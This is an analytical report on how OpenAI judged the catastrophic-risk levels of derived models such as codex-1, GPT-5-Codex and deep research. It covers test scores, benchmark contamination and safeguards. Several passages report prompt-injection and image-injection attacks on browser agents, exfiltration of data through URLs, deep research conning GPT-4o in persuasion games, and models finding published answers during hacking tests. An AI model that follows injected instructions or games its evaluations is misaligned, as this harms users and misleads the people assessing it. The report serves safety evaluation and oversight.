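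OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) concluded that even after this training, gpt-oss did not reach the High capability level in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI also judged that the release would add little to what people could already do with open models. It hadn't given the Chinese open models in its comparison the same training, so it probably underestimated their abilities, which strengthens the second conclusion.

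Most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Neither helped with hacking, because the original model never refused the hacking tests, and the trained one didn't try to browse in 74% of cases and made progress by browsing in only 4%. If OpenAI has already tested a derived model's parent with a browser and without refusals, the parent's score should include much of the gain that gpt-oss made in biology. That lowers the largest plausible gain from further training, which favours keeping the verdict.

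The hacking result is less reassuring for a coding product. According to Wallace and colleagues, gpt-oss failed mostly because of general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon. They weren't surprised that hacking practice changed little, since the model had already had extensive training as an agent. But a company training a model for long software tasks would try to fix those general weaknesses, so a new round of coding training could add more than the hacking practice did.

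The study may also have underestimated the model's ability, because the training sets were small and the software around the model was simple. In the model card, OpenAI says the model's hacking scores are likely lower bounds. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of open releases could reach High capability without any single large jump.

### METR's review

Three outside reviewers examined OpenAI's method before it released gpt-oss: METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11. METR commented after seeing an early draft with preliminary results for a different model, o4-mini, along with transcripts and details of the training data. It didn't assess whether OpenAI should release gpt-oss.

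METR marked six of its 17 recommendations as urgent. Several of the 17 concerned ProtocolQA, the test with errors planted in laboratory protocols. o3 had beaten the expert baselines on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so METR thought this test might be especially important in deciding whether a model counted as High. It asked OpenAI to check that the test was sound and to train the model on more similar material.

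Both requests improved the study. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated the models' ability, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. It also gave gpt-oss the extra practice at finding errors, and built a new test from protocols that aren't available online. No model matched the 80th-percentile expert on the new test either. Another reviewer suggested removing ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly, but OpenAI refused, saying this would leave a major gap.

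OpenAI also chose not to rerun all the tests with stronger agent software, because it expected little gain. That was a reasonable guess given its partial experiments, but it means the scores are lower bounds.

METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six urgent recommendations. The sixth was to publish clear criteria, with reasons, for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it didn't disclose them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. METR suggested that OpenAI could at least share its thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before each round of tests.

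Without those thresholds, nobody outside OpenAI can check the margin condition, even with a good estimate of the gain. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. METR says its conclusions didn't change, but it made one material cut at OpenAI's request. In the passage about the criteria for High, it removed a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft.

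## Keeping the parent's verdict: codex-1 and GPT-5-Codex

On 16 May 2025, a month after it released o3, OpenAI launched Codex, a coding agent that runs on the company's servers. A user connects it to a software project and assigns a task, and the agent works alone for up to about half an hour, editing files and running tests. Its model, codex-1, is a version of o3 that OpenAI trained further on real coding tasks. SAG found codex-1 below High in all three Tracked Categories, as it had found o3. OpenAI published no new biological, cybersecurity or self-improvement results to support this finding, only a comparison on a general coding benchmark.

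OpenAI relied on an existing model's results for three later products too, though it re-ran more of the tests. This is what it reported for each:

| Product | Biology | Cybersecurity | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| codex-1 (May 2025) | nothing new | nothing new | nothing new, unless the coding benchmark counts |
| o3 Operator (May 2025) | tests re-run, no scores given | nothing new | nothing new |
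| GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) | nothing new; treated as High, like GPT-5 | tests re-run, no scores given | not mentioned |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | several tests re-run, with scores | one test re-run | no results discussed |

### OpenAI's argument for codex-1

OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) makes the whole argument in three short paragraphs at the end. It says that OpenAI had already assessed o3, and that the extra training data for codex-1 emphasised human-like coding style and safety "without substantially changing its frontier capability profile". As evidence, it says that codex-1 performs similarly, "e.g. on SWE-bench metrics", to the o3 model OpenAI announced in December 2024. It then reports SAG's finding.

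This is very close to the reasoning in footnote 6 of the framework, although OpenAI didn't cite the footnote. The "e.g." suggests that OpenAI had also compared the two models on other benchmarks, and SAG may have seen unpublished results.

Most of the addendum is about codex-1's behavior, which OpenAI did test again. On OpenAI's standard refusal tests, codex-1 scored at least 0.96 out of 1 in each of 13 categories. OpenAI also wrote two new tests made up of requests for malicious software, and codex-1 refused 97% of the requests in one and 98% in the other. It also trained the model to admit when it couldn't finish a task, which raised the rate of honest answers on a set of artificial examples from 15% to 85%. These results are useful for a coding product, but they don't measure how much harm codex-1 could do if someone got past its refusals.

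One LessWrong commentator, in *The Codex of Ultimate Vibing*, wanted more detail about the catastrophic-risk finding but was content with it overall.

### One benchmark for three kinds of risk

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the project's code and a description of the problem, and has to write a fix. The fix counts only if it passes tests that the model never sees.

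OpenAI gave no scores in the addendum, but it showed some in a chart at launch. According to *Your Robot Dev Team*, a news article about Codex, codex-1 solved 72.1% of the problems in one try and 83.8% in eight, compared with 69.7% and 83.6% for o3 at high reasoning effort. OpenAI left out 23 problems that it couldn't run, so the gap is about 11 of the remaining 477 problems with one try and one problem with eight tries. It's fair to call those results similar. But *Introducing Codex* (OpenAI, 2025) says codex-1 was tested at medium effort, so it did slightly better than o3 on a lower setting, and the gap might have been wider if both had used the same one.

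The benchmark is most relevant to self-improvement. OpenAI had used it as one of five tests in that category for o3, while warning that such tasks are much simpler than the work of a competent research assistant. o3 did worse on the harder tests, reproducing 44% of a set of code changes by OpenAI staff and scoring 18% on PaperBench, which asks a model to replicate recent AI research papers from scratch. Practice at running tests and correcting mistakes could plausibly have raised those two scores more than the SWE-bench score, but OpenAI didn't report either one for codex-1.

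Coding ability is a looser guide to hacking ability. In the launch chart, o4-mini, the smaller model that OpenAI released alongside o3, scored three points below o3 on OpenAI's internal software tasks (67% against 70%). On the professional CTF challenges, it was 18 points behind (41% against 59%). The comparison is rough, because the numbers come from different rounds of testing and o4-mini beat o3 on Pattern Labs' tests of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but it would still be unwise to infer one score from the other.

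SWE-bench is almost no help in judging biological risk. A model could double its score at fixing Python projects without learning anything about growing a virus, or the reverse. Biology was also the category in which o3 was closest to High, so the evidence was weakest where OpenAI had the least room for error. The better argument for keeping the biology verdict is that coding practice is unlikely to teach much biology. This is sensible, but it depends on what was in the training data.

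### The December o3 and the April o3

OpenAI's system card assessed the o3 that it released in April 2025, but the addendum compares codex-1 with the o3 that it announced in December 2024. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests AI models on abstract puzzles, that these are different models. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released o3 can't use as much computing power when answering, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products.

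The difference can be large. The December model scored 76% on ARC Prize's original puzzles with limited computing power and 88% with much more, while the released o3 scored 53% at medium effort. Some of that gap is specific to the puzzles, because OpenAI had included 75% of the puzzle dataset in the December model's training. Even so, findings about one o3 can't safely be applied to the other. If the December model was the stronger of the two and codex-1 matched it, codex-1 could be stronger than the o3 that SAG had found below High.

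OpenAI could easily have avoided the problem. The o3 in its launch chart appears to be the released one, and codex-1's scores are also similar to that model's. OpenAI didn't explain why it chose the December model for the addendum. It may have made codex-1 from that earlier version, but this is a guess. If so, the model in the system card is closer to a sibling of codex-1 than a parent.

### OpenAI stops using SWE-bench Verified

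In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same. It explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six experienced engineers had reviewed each of the 138 problems that o3 didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts, and OpenAI's researchers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some of the hidden tests rejected correct fixes because they required a particular detail, such as a function name that the problem description never mentioned. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

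That comes to 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything else would score 83.6%. In eight tries, codex-1 scored 83.8% and o3 scored 83.6%. The near-exact match is partly luck, since OpenAI ran the two models on slightly fewer problems and a model can sometimes pass a faulty test. But both models seem to have been close to the highest score they could fairly get, and two models at that ceiling would score alike even if one were much more capable. The one-try scores are more informative because they are well below the ceiling.

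OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. It used GPT-5 to question three newer models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of certain problems or their official fixes from memory. OpenAI didn't test o3 or codex-1 this way. But if o3 had memorised some fixes, codex-1 would probably have retained them, and the two would have scored alike on those problems whatever effect the further training had.

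None of this was public in May 2025, when SWE-bench Verified was a standard measure of coding ability. In 2026, OpenAI complained mainly about progress at the top of the scale, where the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The benchmark was a reasonable way to check whether codex-1 had become a dramatically better programmer, although it was never designed to show whether a model had become more dangerous.

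### The case for keeping o3's verdict

OpenAI had better grounds for its decision than the addendum suggests. The training was narrow, and o3 was some way below High in cybersecurity. When Wallace and colleagues later trained gpt-oss directly on hacking, its scores hardly changed. Ordinary coding practice would probably not have raised o3 to High.

codex-1 also worked in a container with no internet access while the agent was in control, so it couldn't flood a website with traffic or break into a live system. Two new monitors looked for malicious requests. But a finding that a model is below High is supposed to hold without these safeguards. OpenAI listed the lack of internet access among its protections against product risks and left it out of the Preparedness argument.

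On 3 June, 18 days after the launch, OpenAI began letting users give Codex internet access during tasks. If SAG's finding had depended on the closed container, SAG would have had to make a new one by then. OpenAI also released a small coding model on launch day, made from o4-mini, for a version of Codex that runs on the user's own computer. The addendum doesn't cover that model.

OpenAI was very probably right that codex-1 was below High, at least in cybersecurity, though it had published little evidence for this. It later reported that GPT-5-Codex was stronger than its predecessors in cybersecurity and still below High. Unless OpenAI had raised the threshold in the meantime, codex-1 must have been below it too.

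### Operator moves to o3

A week after launching Codex, OpenAI faced the same choice with Operator, its browser agent, which looks at the screen, clicks and types. OpenAI had released Operator in January 2025 with a model made from GPT-4o, and was now replacing that model with one made from o3. In the addendum for the new version, OpenAI (2025) wrote that o3 Operator "inherits 'Below High' capability levels" in all three categories.

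It gave two reasons. The model had received minimal additional training, which included safety data about when to refuse a task or ask the user for confirmation. The model also had no built-in access to a coding environment or a command line, although it kept o3's coding skills. The second reason presumably applies to hacking and self-improvement, since both involve running code. But it isn't conclusive, because a model that controls a browser could in principle open a coding tool on a website.

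OpenAI then ran its biology tests on o3 Operator, which it hadn't reported doing for codex-1, and the model did worse than o3. Biology was a good choice of test because a small gain there could have changed the verdict. However, OpenAI published no scores and didn't say whether it had used a helpful-only version. If it tested the release version, the lower result could partly reflect the extra training in refusing.

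OpenAI reported no new hacking or self-improvement tests, but it repeated the behavioural tests from the earlier Operator. The new model asked for confirmation in 94% of the cases where it should have, up from 92%. Prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in a web page or email to hijack the agent, succeeded against it 20% of the time, down from 23%.

### GPT-5-Codex: one verdict kept, one tested again

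OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5-Codex, a version trained further for coding, in September. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) describes the training in nearly the same words used for codex-1, including the emphasis on human-like coding style. This time OpenAI treated biology and cybersecurity differently.

In biology, OpenAI carried over GPT-5's High classification to GPT-5-Codex, switched on the safeguards it had built for GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent, and reported no new results. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5's own classification as a precaution, taken without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

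SAG had found GPT-5 below High in cybersecurity. OpenAI reran its CTF challenges and simulated network tests on GPT-5-Codex and reported "significant improvement" on both, but SAG found that the new model was still below High. OpenAI gave no figures, so the addendum doesn't show how far below the threshold the model was.

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* later quoted OpenAI's CTF score for GPT-5 as 27%, and a LessWrong post, *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, later gave 50% for GPT-5-Codex. Both articles report the same score for the next Codex model, so the numbers probably come from the same test. If so, GPT-5-Codex solved almost twice as many challenges as its parent. These scores can't be compared with o3's 59%, which must have come from a different set of challenges or a different scoring method.

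This weakens the argument for codex-1. OpenAI presented both rounds of training as largely about coding style, yet the one model for which it reported hacking results had improved significantly. GPT-5-Codex's training may well have been more ambitious. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), the training covered building whole projects, debugging and reviewing code, and the model could work alone for more than seven hours. Codex-1 may therefore not have improved as much, but an emphasis on style is poor evidence that a model hasn't become better at hacking.

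Codex was no longer confined to a closed container, which gave OpenAI another reason to repeat the cybersecurity tests, though OpenAI didn't cite it. Users could run Codex on their own computers, let it search the web, and approve commands outside its sandbox. OpenAI also added monitoring and published advice on running the agent securely, in preparation for more capable models.

The addendum doesn't mention self-improvement, an odd omission for a coding model, since the threshold for High depends on how much a model helps OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI reported that Codex was by then reviewing the vast majority of the company's code changes. GPT-5-Codex may have been far below the threshold, but OpenAI didn't publish a finding.

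### Why it is safer to inherit a High verdict

A mistake has more serious consequences when the parent is below High than when it is High. Suppose again that High begins at 100 on some scale, and that further training can move a model up or down by as much as 10 points. If the parent is at 105, the new model will be between 95 and 115. If OpenAI treats the new model as High without testing it, the worst mistake it can make about this threshold is to put High safeguards on a model at 95. If the parent is at 95 and OpenAI assumes the new model is also below High, it could release a model at 105 without the safeguards its policy requires.

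Unnecessary safeguards might make Codex refuse harmless requests, such as those from a biologist writing software to analyse gene sequences. But users complain about refusals, so OpenAI would hear about the mistake and could correct it. If OpenAI wrongly assumed that a model was below High, it might not learn of the mistake until somebody used the model to do harm.

New tests are also less useful when the parent model is already rated High. For GPT-5-Codex, more biology tests could have changed the outcome only if they showed that the model had become much less capable than GPT-5 or had reached Critical. Training on coding was unlikely to cause either change.

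OpenAI published no test of how well its biology safeguards worked in GPT-5-Codex, a model that programmers use by exchanging long files of code and command output with it.

### GPT-5.5 Pro: the same model with more computing power

GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, isn't strictly a derived model, because OpenAI didn't train it further. It is GPT-5.5 on a setting that uses parallel computation to pursue several lines of reasoning at once. OpenAI had offered a similar Pro setting for GPT-5. It judged that GPT-5's safety results were "strong proxies" for that setting and did not repeat its tests of the model's behaviour there.

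In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company kept this rule but added an exception. It would test Pro separately where the setting "could materially impact the relevant risks or appropriate safeguards posture". It used the exception for several biology tests:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Level for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | below 80% | 81.67% | 80%, the experts' consensus score |
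| General biochemistry | 32.32% | 39.26% | a jump of 30% over GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Picking out the protein that binds | 0.4% | 0.0% | 50% |
| Designing DNA sequences | 13.82% | 16.5% | 80% |

Pro scored far below OpenAI's threshold for concern on three of these tests, but on tacit knowledge it passed the experts' consensus score and GPT-5.5 did not. The two have identical weights, so the difference came from extra computing power alone. This didn't affect the classification, because OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.5 as High in biology. If GPT-5.5 had been just below High, its result on this test would have been a poor proxy for Pro's.

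OpenAI re-ran fewer tests in cybersecurity, where it was also treating GPT-5.5 as High. It tested Pro on CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can find and exploit known types of flaw in web applications, and GPT-5.5 and Pro both scored slightly higher than earlier models. It skipped the CTF challenges for Pro because GPT-5.5 had already reached the top of that test, and its table of simulated network attacks doesn't include Pro. The remaining question was whether GPT-5.5 had reached Critical, so OpenAI had it spend days at a time looking for flaws in widely used software, with many lines of investigation running in parallel. This covers much of what Pro might add, though it isn't a test of Pro itself.

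The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, thought it was fine in most cases to test Pro only where the setting makes a difference. Self-improvement, the one category in which OpenAI wasn't treating the model as High, deserves the most scrutiny, and OpenAI discussed no Pro results for it. The model was probably well below the High threshold. On a set of 20 research and engineering problems that had each held up a major OpenAI project for at least a day, the best of the three models OpenAI compared solved 5.8%.

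## Running the full tests on deep research

OpenAI released deep research on 2 February 2025. The model was fine-tuned from an early version of o3, which was still unreleased, so there was no published risk assessment to reuse. The closest published results were for o3-mini, a smaller and faster reasoning model whose system card OpenAI (2025) had issued two days before. OpenAI ran its catastrophic-risk tests on deep research itself, in every area that its framework then covered.

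OpenAI didn't explain this choice. The missing verdict is the most likely reason, but the 2023 framework, which was still in force, also called for new tests after any non-trivial gain in capability.

OpenAI published its *Deep Research System Card* on 25 February 2025. SAG had rated the model Medium in all four areas of the 2023 scale, the highest rating at which OpenAI could release it. It was the first OpenAI model to reach Medium in cybersecurity.

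| Area | o3-mini (31 January) | deep research (25 February) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium | Medium |
| Cybersecurity | Low | Medium |
| Persuasion | Medium | Medium |
| Model autonomy | Medium | Medium |

### How OpenAI set up the tests

OpenAI had made deep research by using reinforcement learning to train the early version of o3 on web research tasks. The model learned to search, click, scroll, read files and run Python code for calculations and graphs. Another reasoning model graded its work against either a known correct answer or a list of criteria.

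OpenAI tested two versions of deep research. It launched the "post-mitigation" version, which had all its safety training. The "pre-mitigation" version, which lacked the extra safety training, existed only for research and had the same purpose as o3's helpful-only version. Testers could run each version with or without a browser, which gives up to four scores on a test. Turning the browser off shows what the model can do with its own knowledge and reasoning. On long-form questions about making biological weapons, the pre-mitigation version scored above 20% at every stage without a browser, while the post-mitigation version refused and scored zero on the practical steps.

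OpenAI also adapted the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, for multiple-choice questions, long answers or multi-step tasks. On the hacking challenges and SWE-bench Verified, it adjusted the settings and tools by hand to improve results, but only for the pre-mitigation version without a browser. A gap between the two versions on those tests could therefore come from the adjustments as well as the safety training.

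OpenAI calculated the margins of error from how much the model's results varied over repeated attempts at the same problems. It did not account for chance variation in which problems were chosen, and acknowledged that this can make the margins too narrow.

OpenAI published no scores for the early o3 before its web research training, so the card shows how capable deep research was but not how much the training had added. A before-and-after comparison would be the most useful one for deciding when a derived model needs new tests. OpenAI may have had the earlier scores. In a 3 February note to *Introducing deep research* (2025), it announced that it had tested "the early version of o3 that powers deep research" and found it to be Medium risk, but that phrase could mean either the model before this training or the finished product.

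### Hacking challenges

For cybersecurity, OpenAI tested the model on more than 100 public CTF challenges covering attacks on web applications, reverse engineering, flaws in running programs, cryptography and a few other skills. The model worked in Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with common hacking tools. OpenAI ran it 16 times on each challenge and reported pass@12, as it later did for o3.

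| Level of challenge | o3-mini | deep research, no browser | deep research, browser | o3 (April), no browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 61% | 82% | 92% | 89% |
| Collegiate | 21% | 55% | 91% | 68% |
| Professional | 21% | 47% | 70% | 59% |

The deep research scores are for the release version. Even without a browser, the model scored high enough for a Medium rating, and on the collegiate challenges it did nearly three times as well as o1, OpenAI's previous large reasoning model.

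Most of this ability probably came from the parent model, the early o3. OpenAI had trained deep research to do web research, not to hack, and the o3 it released in April did even better without a browser. If so, OpenAI would probably have rated the early o3 Medium in cybersecurity too, and could have carried that rating over to deep research without error. But this is a guess that relies on later results. In February, carrying over the rating of the most recent model with a published card would have meant rating deep research Low.

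OpenAI did not think the release posed a significant risk to the public. Someone solving a CTF challenge has one clear task and a hint, and knows the system has a flaw. A real attacker may need to link several flaws, avoid detection and work out which weaknesses matter. OpenAI planned to build realistic networks for its models to attack, and reported results from two when it released o3.

### When the answers are online

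With a browser, deep research's score on the collegiate challenges rose from 55% to 91%, but this increase may overstate the gain in hacking ability. OpenAI had taken the challenges from public competitions, and people often publish their solutions, known as writeups. OpenAI read through the model's attempts and found many in which the model had come across crucial steps or the hidden string itself.

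An attempt is clearly contaminated if the model opens a writeup and copies the string. It is less clear when the model comes across part of a solution, or a challenge's source code, without looking for it. The model may also look for a solution and find only a writeup of a different challenge. OpenAI doesn't count that as contamination, and a person learning to hack would read such writeups too.

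Pass@12 makes the problem worse. Suppose the model can't solve a challenge by itself but finds the published answer in one attempt out of ten. Its pass@1 is 10%, but its pass@12 is about 72%, so occasionally finding the answer online looks like a fairly reliable ability to solve the challenge.

OpenAI therefore removed the contaminated attempts and recalculated the scores at pass@1. It couldn't use pass@12 because some challenges no longer had twelve usable attempts.

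| Level of challenge | Browser, all attempts | Browser, contaminated attempts removed |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| Collegiate | 56.8% | 39.0% |
| Professional | 29.6% | 17.7% |

The professional score fell by about 40% of its original value, and the high-school score by only 6%. After the correction, the scores with and without a browser differed by less than the margin of error. OpenAI concluded that browsing might not make the model meaningfully better at hacking, and that most of the apparent gain came from finding answers.

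Removing attempts can make the score too high or too low. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a challenge. In six it finds a writeup and succeeds, and it succeeds in two of the other ten. The score is 50% with all attempts included and 20% with the six removed. If the model searched for a writeup only when it was stuck, and would have failed all six without one, its true success rate would be 2 in 16, or 12.5%. If it would have solved two of the six anyway, the true rate would be 25%.

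The tests without a browser are a good check on this because their results need no correction. OpenAI had made sure that every challenge could still be solved offline, for instance by downloading the necessary software in advance. The two methods gave similar results, which makes OpenAI's conclusion more convincing, although the margin of error could still hide a modest benefit from browsing.

The conclusion is also limited because OpenAI's corrected scores leave out attempts in which the model found and applied a writeup. Those attempts are a little like what real attackers often do, which is to use published methods to break into systems whose owners haven't fixed a known flaw. Leaving them out is right for measuring whether the model can solve new problems, but it gives less idea of how much a browser helps someone attack old software with well-known weaknesses.

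None of this affected SAG's rating, because the scores were below OpenAI's threshold for High even with every contaminated attempt counted as a success. If these inflated scores had been above the threshold, the rating would have depended on how well OpenAI could separate cheating from skill.

OpenAI planned to block websites that contain answers, build software to estimate how much contamination affects a score, and write new tests whose solutions have never been online. It had already blocked several sites when testing deep research on GAIA, a public set of practical questions, because it found that the answers had leaked widely. It later used the same contamination checks on ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes as a combination of deep research and Operator.

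### Biology

OpenAI sorted its biology tests by risk of contamination. SecureBio's virology questions and the tacit-knowledge questions were unpublished. The other three tests in this table used published material.

| Test | deep research | Level for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing virology experiments (350 questions) | 55% with browser; 62% before safety training | above the average human score |
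| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 68% without browser, 72% with | 63%, the 80th-percentile expert; 80%, the experts' consensus |
| Errors in laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 27% without browser, 28% with | 42%, the experts' median; 54%, their consensus |
| Laboratory protocols (BioLP-Bench) | above the expert score | 38.4%, the expert score |
| Hazardous knowledge (WMDP, 1,520 questions) | 90% with browser | 86%, both o1 and o3-mini |

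OpenAI's card lists the two tacit-knowledge scores in the opposite order, but OpenAI also reports that browsing added four points, so 72% must be the score with a browser.

Browsing seems to have helped the model on the virology questions. The answers weren't online, so the model couldn't have looked them up, but it found useful background information and its score improved. When Wallace and colleagues later trained gpt-oss for biology and hacking, a browser also helped in biology but did almost nothing for hacking. A browser can find the written facts that laboratory problems often depend on, but a CTF solver still has to make an attack work on a specific system.

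The results were mixed. Deep research outscored the 80th-percentile expert on tacit knowledge but scored far below the median expert at finding errors in protocols. The release version scored 55% in virology, lower than the 59% OpenAI had reported for o1 in January. Safety training may have lowered its score, since the pre-mitigation version scored 62%.

OpenAI also asked biosecurity experts from Signature Science, a consulting firm, to use the pre-mitigation version to look for ideas for new biological threats. They found it meaningfully better than o1 at connecting knowledge from different sources. But in 31 design scenarios, none of its help reached High or Critical, and it couldn't produce an answer that was both new and technically feasible. A different group of experts looked at the test results, used the model briefly and judged that it would not fully enable an average novice to make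 a biological threat.

"Fully enable" is a demanding standard, because a novice could get a great deal of help and still fail. The 2023 definition of High was based on whether a model gave meaningfully better help to people with basic training. The second group's judgment is therefore weaker evidence for a rating below High than the 31 scenarios are, and those scenarios covered new threats rather than novices copying known ones.

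Despite the Medium rating, OpenAI warned that several of its biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to be able to do so soon. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had said in the o3-mini system card that its models could not replace hands-on laboratory skills and so did not enable non-experts to create such threats.

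The published scores don't explain such a large change in tone. Deep research scored four points higher than o3-mini's best version on tacit knowledge and five points higher on ProtocolQA. OpenAI didn't say which tests had prompted the warning. The warning covered its models in general, so OpenAI may also have been thinking of results from models it hadn't released, including o3. It repeated the warning in o3's card in April.

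OpenAI also reported fewer biology tests for deep research than for o3-mini. In January, it had reported how well its models could do practical jobs through a browser, such as ordering DNA from a supplier's website, and how much they helped seven biologists over a week of use. The deep research card includes neither test. The browser test would have been especially relevant because deep research works in a browser, though it reads websites and writes reports and has less reason to place orders.

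On nuclear and radiological weapons, deep research scored three points above o1 on general questions and 74% on a harder set of expert questions. OpenAI believed the model couldn't meaningfully help anyone build such weapons, but the company couldn't test every step because it had no access to classified information.

### Model autonomy

Under the 2023 framework, model autonomy covered an AI's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and improve AI systems. Deep research received its Medium rating mainly because it solved 68% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, 20 points more than o1. The benchmark is public, but the model scored no higher with a browser, so OpenAI found no sign that it was looking up answers.

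Deep research also did better than any earlier model at reproducing code changes by OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI ran that test only without a browser, to keep its private code from leaking onto the internet. Deep research solved nearly half the coding tasks in a set of paid freelance programming jobs.

Longer research tasks were much harder for deep research. In 75 machine-learning competitions, it earned at least a bronze medal 11% of the time. OpenAI decided that the model lacked the open-ended research ability needed for a High rating. It also scored 79% on coding questions from OpenAI's job interviews, below o3-mini's 92%, although it was more capable on most other tests. A derived model can be more capable than an earlier one in a risk area but still score lower on a particular test in that area, which is a reason to use several tests.

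### How product limits entered the persuasion rating

OpenAI used three persuasion tests. In one, people read posts by Reddit users who had asked others to change their minds, then rated replies from humans and models. A random reply from deep research had an 80–90% chance of being rated higher than a random human reply, about the same as for o1 and o3-mini. The other two tests were games against GPT-4o. Playing a con artist, deep research persuaded GPT-4o to pay in 36% of conversations. In the other game, it tricked GPT-4o into saying a secret word 24% of the time, compared with 62% for o3-mini.

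OpenAI had justified o3-mini's Medium rating by ability alone, saying that the model wrote about as persuasively as people do but no better than the best human writers. For deep research, OpenAI granted that the model "writes impressive structured arguments", but said it was slow, used a lot of computing power and had "low rate limits", so each user could make only a few requests. Anyone running a mass persuasion campaign would probably prefer a cheaper and faster model.

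This is a sensible point about how people might misuse the product, since a task took 5 to 30 minutes and at launch a Pro subscriber could run only 100 a month. But a rate limit isn't part of what a model can do, and OpenAI can change it quickly. A capability rating that depends on a rate limit can therefore go out of date without any further training.

SAG would probably have chosen Medium anyway, because deep research scored no better on the tests than o3-mini, which was also rated Medium. The 2023 framework gave each model a second rating that took safety measures into account, so OpenAI could reasonably have counted strict limits as one of those measures. But it didn't list them among the model's safeguards or commit to rating persuasion again if the limits changed.

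The limits soon changed. On the day the card came out, the developer Simon Willison (2025) noted on his blog that Pro subscribers now had 120 requests a month and subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan had 10. On 24 April, OpenAI raised these limits to 250 and 25 and gave free users five requests, partly by using a lighter version of deep research. This version was also a derived model, made from o4-mini. The short announcement includes no safety results for this model.

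OpenAI had also appeared to make wider access depend on its persuasion research. In the card's original text, as quoted in All Global News' *Why OpenAI Isn't Releasing Deep Research via API*, the company wrote that it would offer the model only in ChatGPT, not the API, until it had rethought how it assessed persuasion. The API lets developers use a model from their own software, which makes it much easier to produce text in bulk. OpenAI then told reporters that the wording was a mistake. According to an update to TechCrunch's *Why OpenAI isn't bringing deep research to its API just yet*, the company said its persuasion research was unrelated to the API decision, and it revised the card.

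The correction removed the only stated link between the persuasion rating and how people could access the model. Seven weeks after publishing the card, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework. It later offered deep research to developers, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models*. Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy at RAND Europe, told Fortune that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or address it through its usage rules.

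### Hijacking and personal data

Browsing the web may also create risks that the original model didn't have, and OpenAI tested several of them. Before safety training, attacks that hid instructions in text succeeded in 1.5% to 4% of attempts, depending on the attacker's goal. Attacks that used images succeeded in up to 18.5% of attempts. After the training, no type of attack succeeded more than 2.6% of the time, though OpenAI ran fewer than 40 tests of each image attack.

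OpenAI also stopped the model from making up web addresses, because a hijacked model could send a user's private data to an attacker by putting it in an address. The Python tool had no internet connection, which made it harder to use for attacks.

Deep research also raised privacy concerns because it could gather scattered facts about a person into one report. On 55 hand-written test cases, the release version followed OpenAI's rules on personal data 96% of the time, versus 69% for a version without the protections. One outside tester used deep research to find the social media accounts and communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence.

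### Three weeks without a system card

OpenAI launched deep research on 2 February for subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan, and extended access to Pro users in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area three days later. It published the system card 23 days after the launch, on the day Plus subscribers got access. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* later listed the launch among moves by OpenAI that had worried safety experts.

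Within days of the release, the blog post *We're in Deep Research* complained that OpenAI had launched a product built on the full o3 without publishing a system card, describing any outside testing or explaining why it had done neither. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher quoted in the post, couldn't tell whether OpenAI had already finished its tests or would withdraw the product if later ones showed a High capability. He agreed that staged releases are useful, but objected to the idea that "anything goes" if the price is $200 a month.

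OpenAI answered part of this in its note of 3 February. The company said that it had completed its safety tests and internal reviews, that the model was Medium risk, and that it would publish a card when Plus users got access. *We're in Deep Research* also reported, based on contact with OpenAI, that the company tested models before any release, however limited, but considered itself bound to publish the results only when a model reached Plus users, free users or the API.

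The author didn't think a Pro-only release was meaningfully limited, since anyone could pay $200 and a determined user could open several accounts. The post also described the delay as against the spirit of AI companies' promises, made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul, to publish safety information with significant new models. Still, the author thought deep research was probably safe and had some sympathy for the view that a slow product with few users could do little harm.

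Having few users limits the total amount of misuse, and OpenAI could watch them more closely. But it protects less well against catastrophic risk, because one capable attacker might be enough, and the price would do little to keep such a person out.

It's also unclear how much of the testing OpenAI had finished by 2 February. OpenAI says in the card that it ran its Preparedness tests before giving Pro users access, then did more human probing and automated testing of some risks before widening the release. OpenAI doesn't date the individual results, so the corrections for browsing contamination, for instance, could have come before or after the launch.

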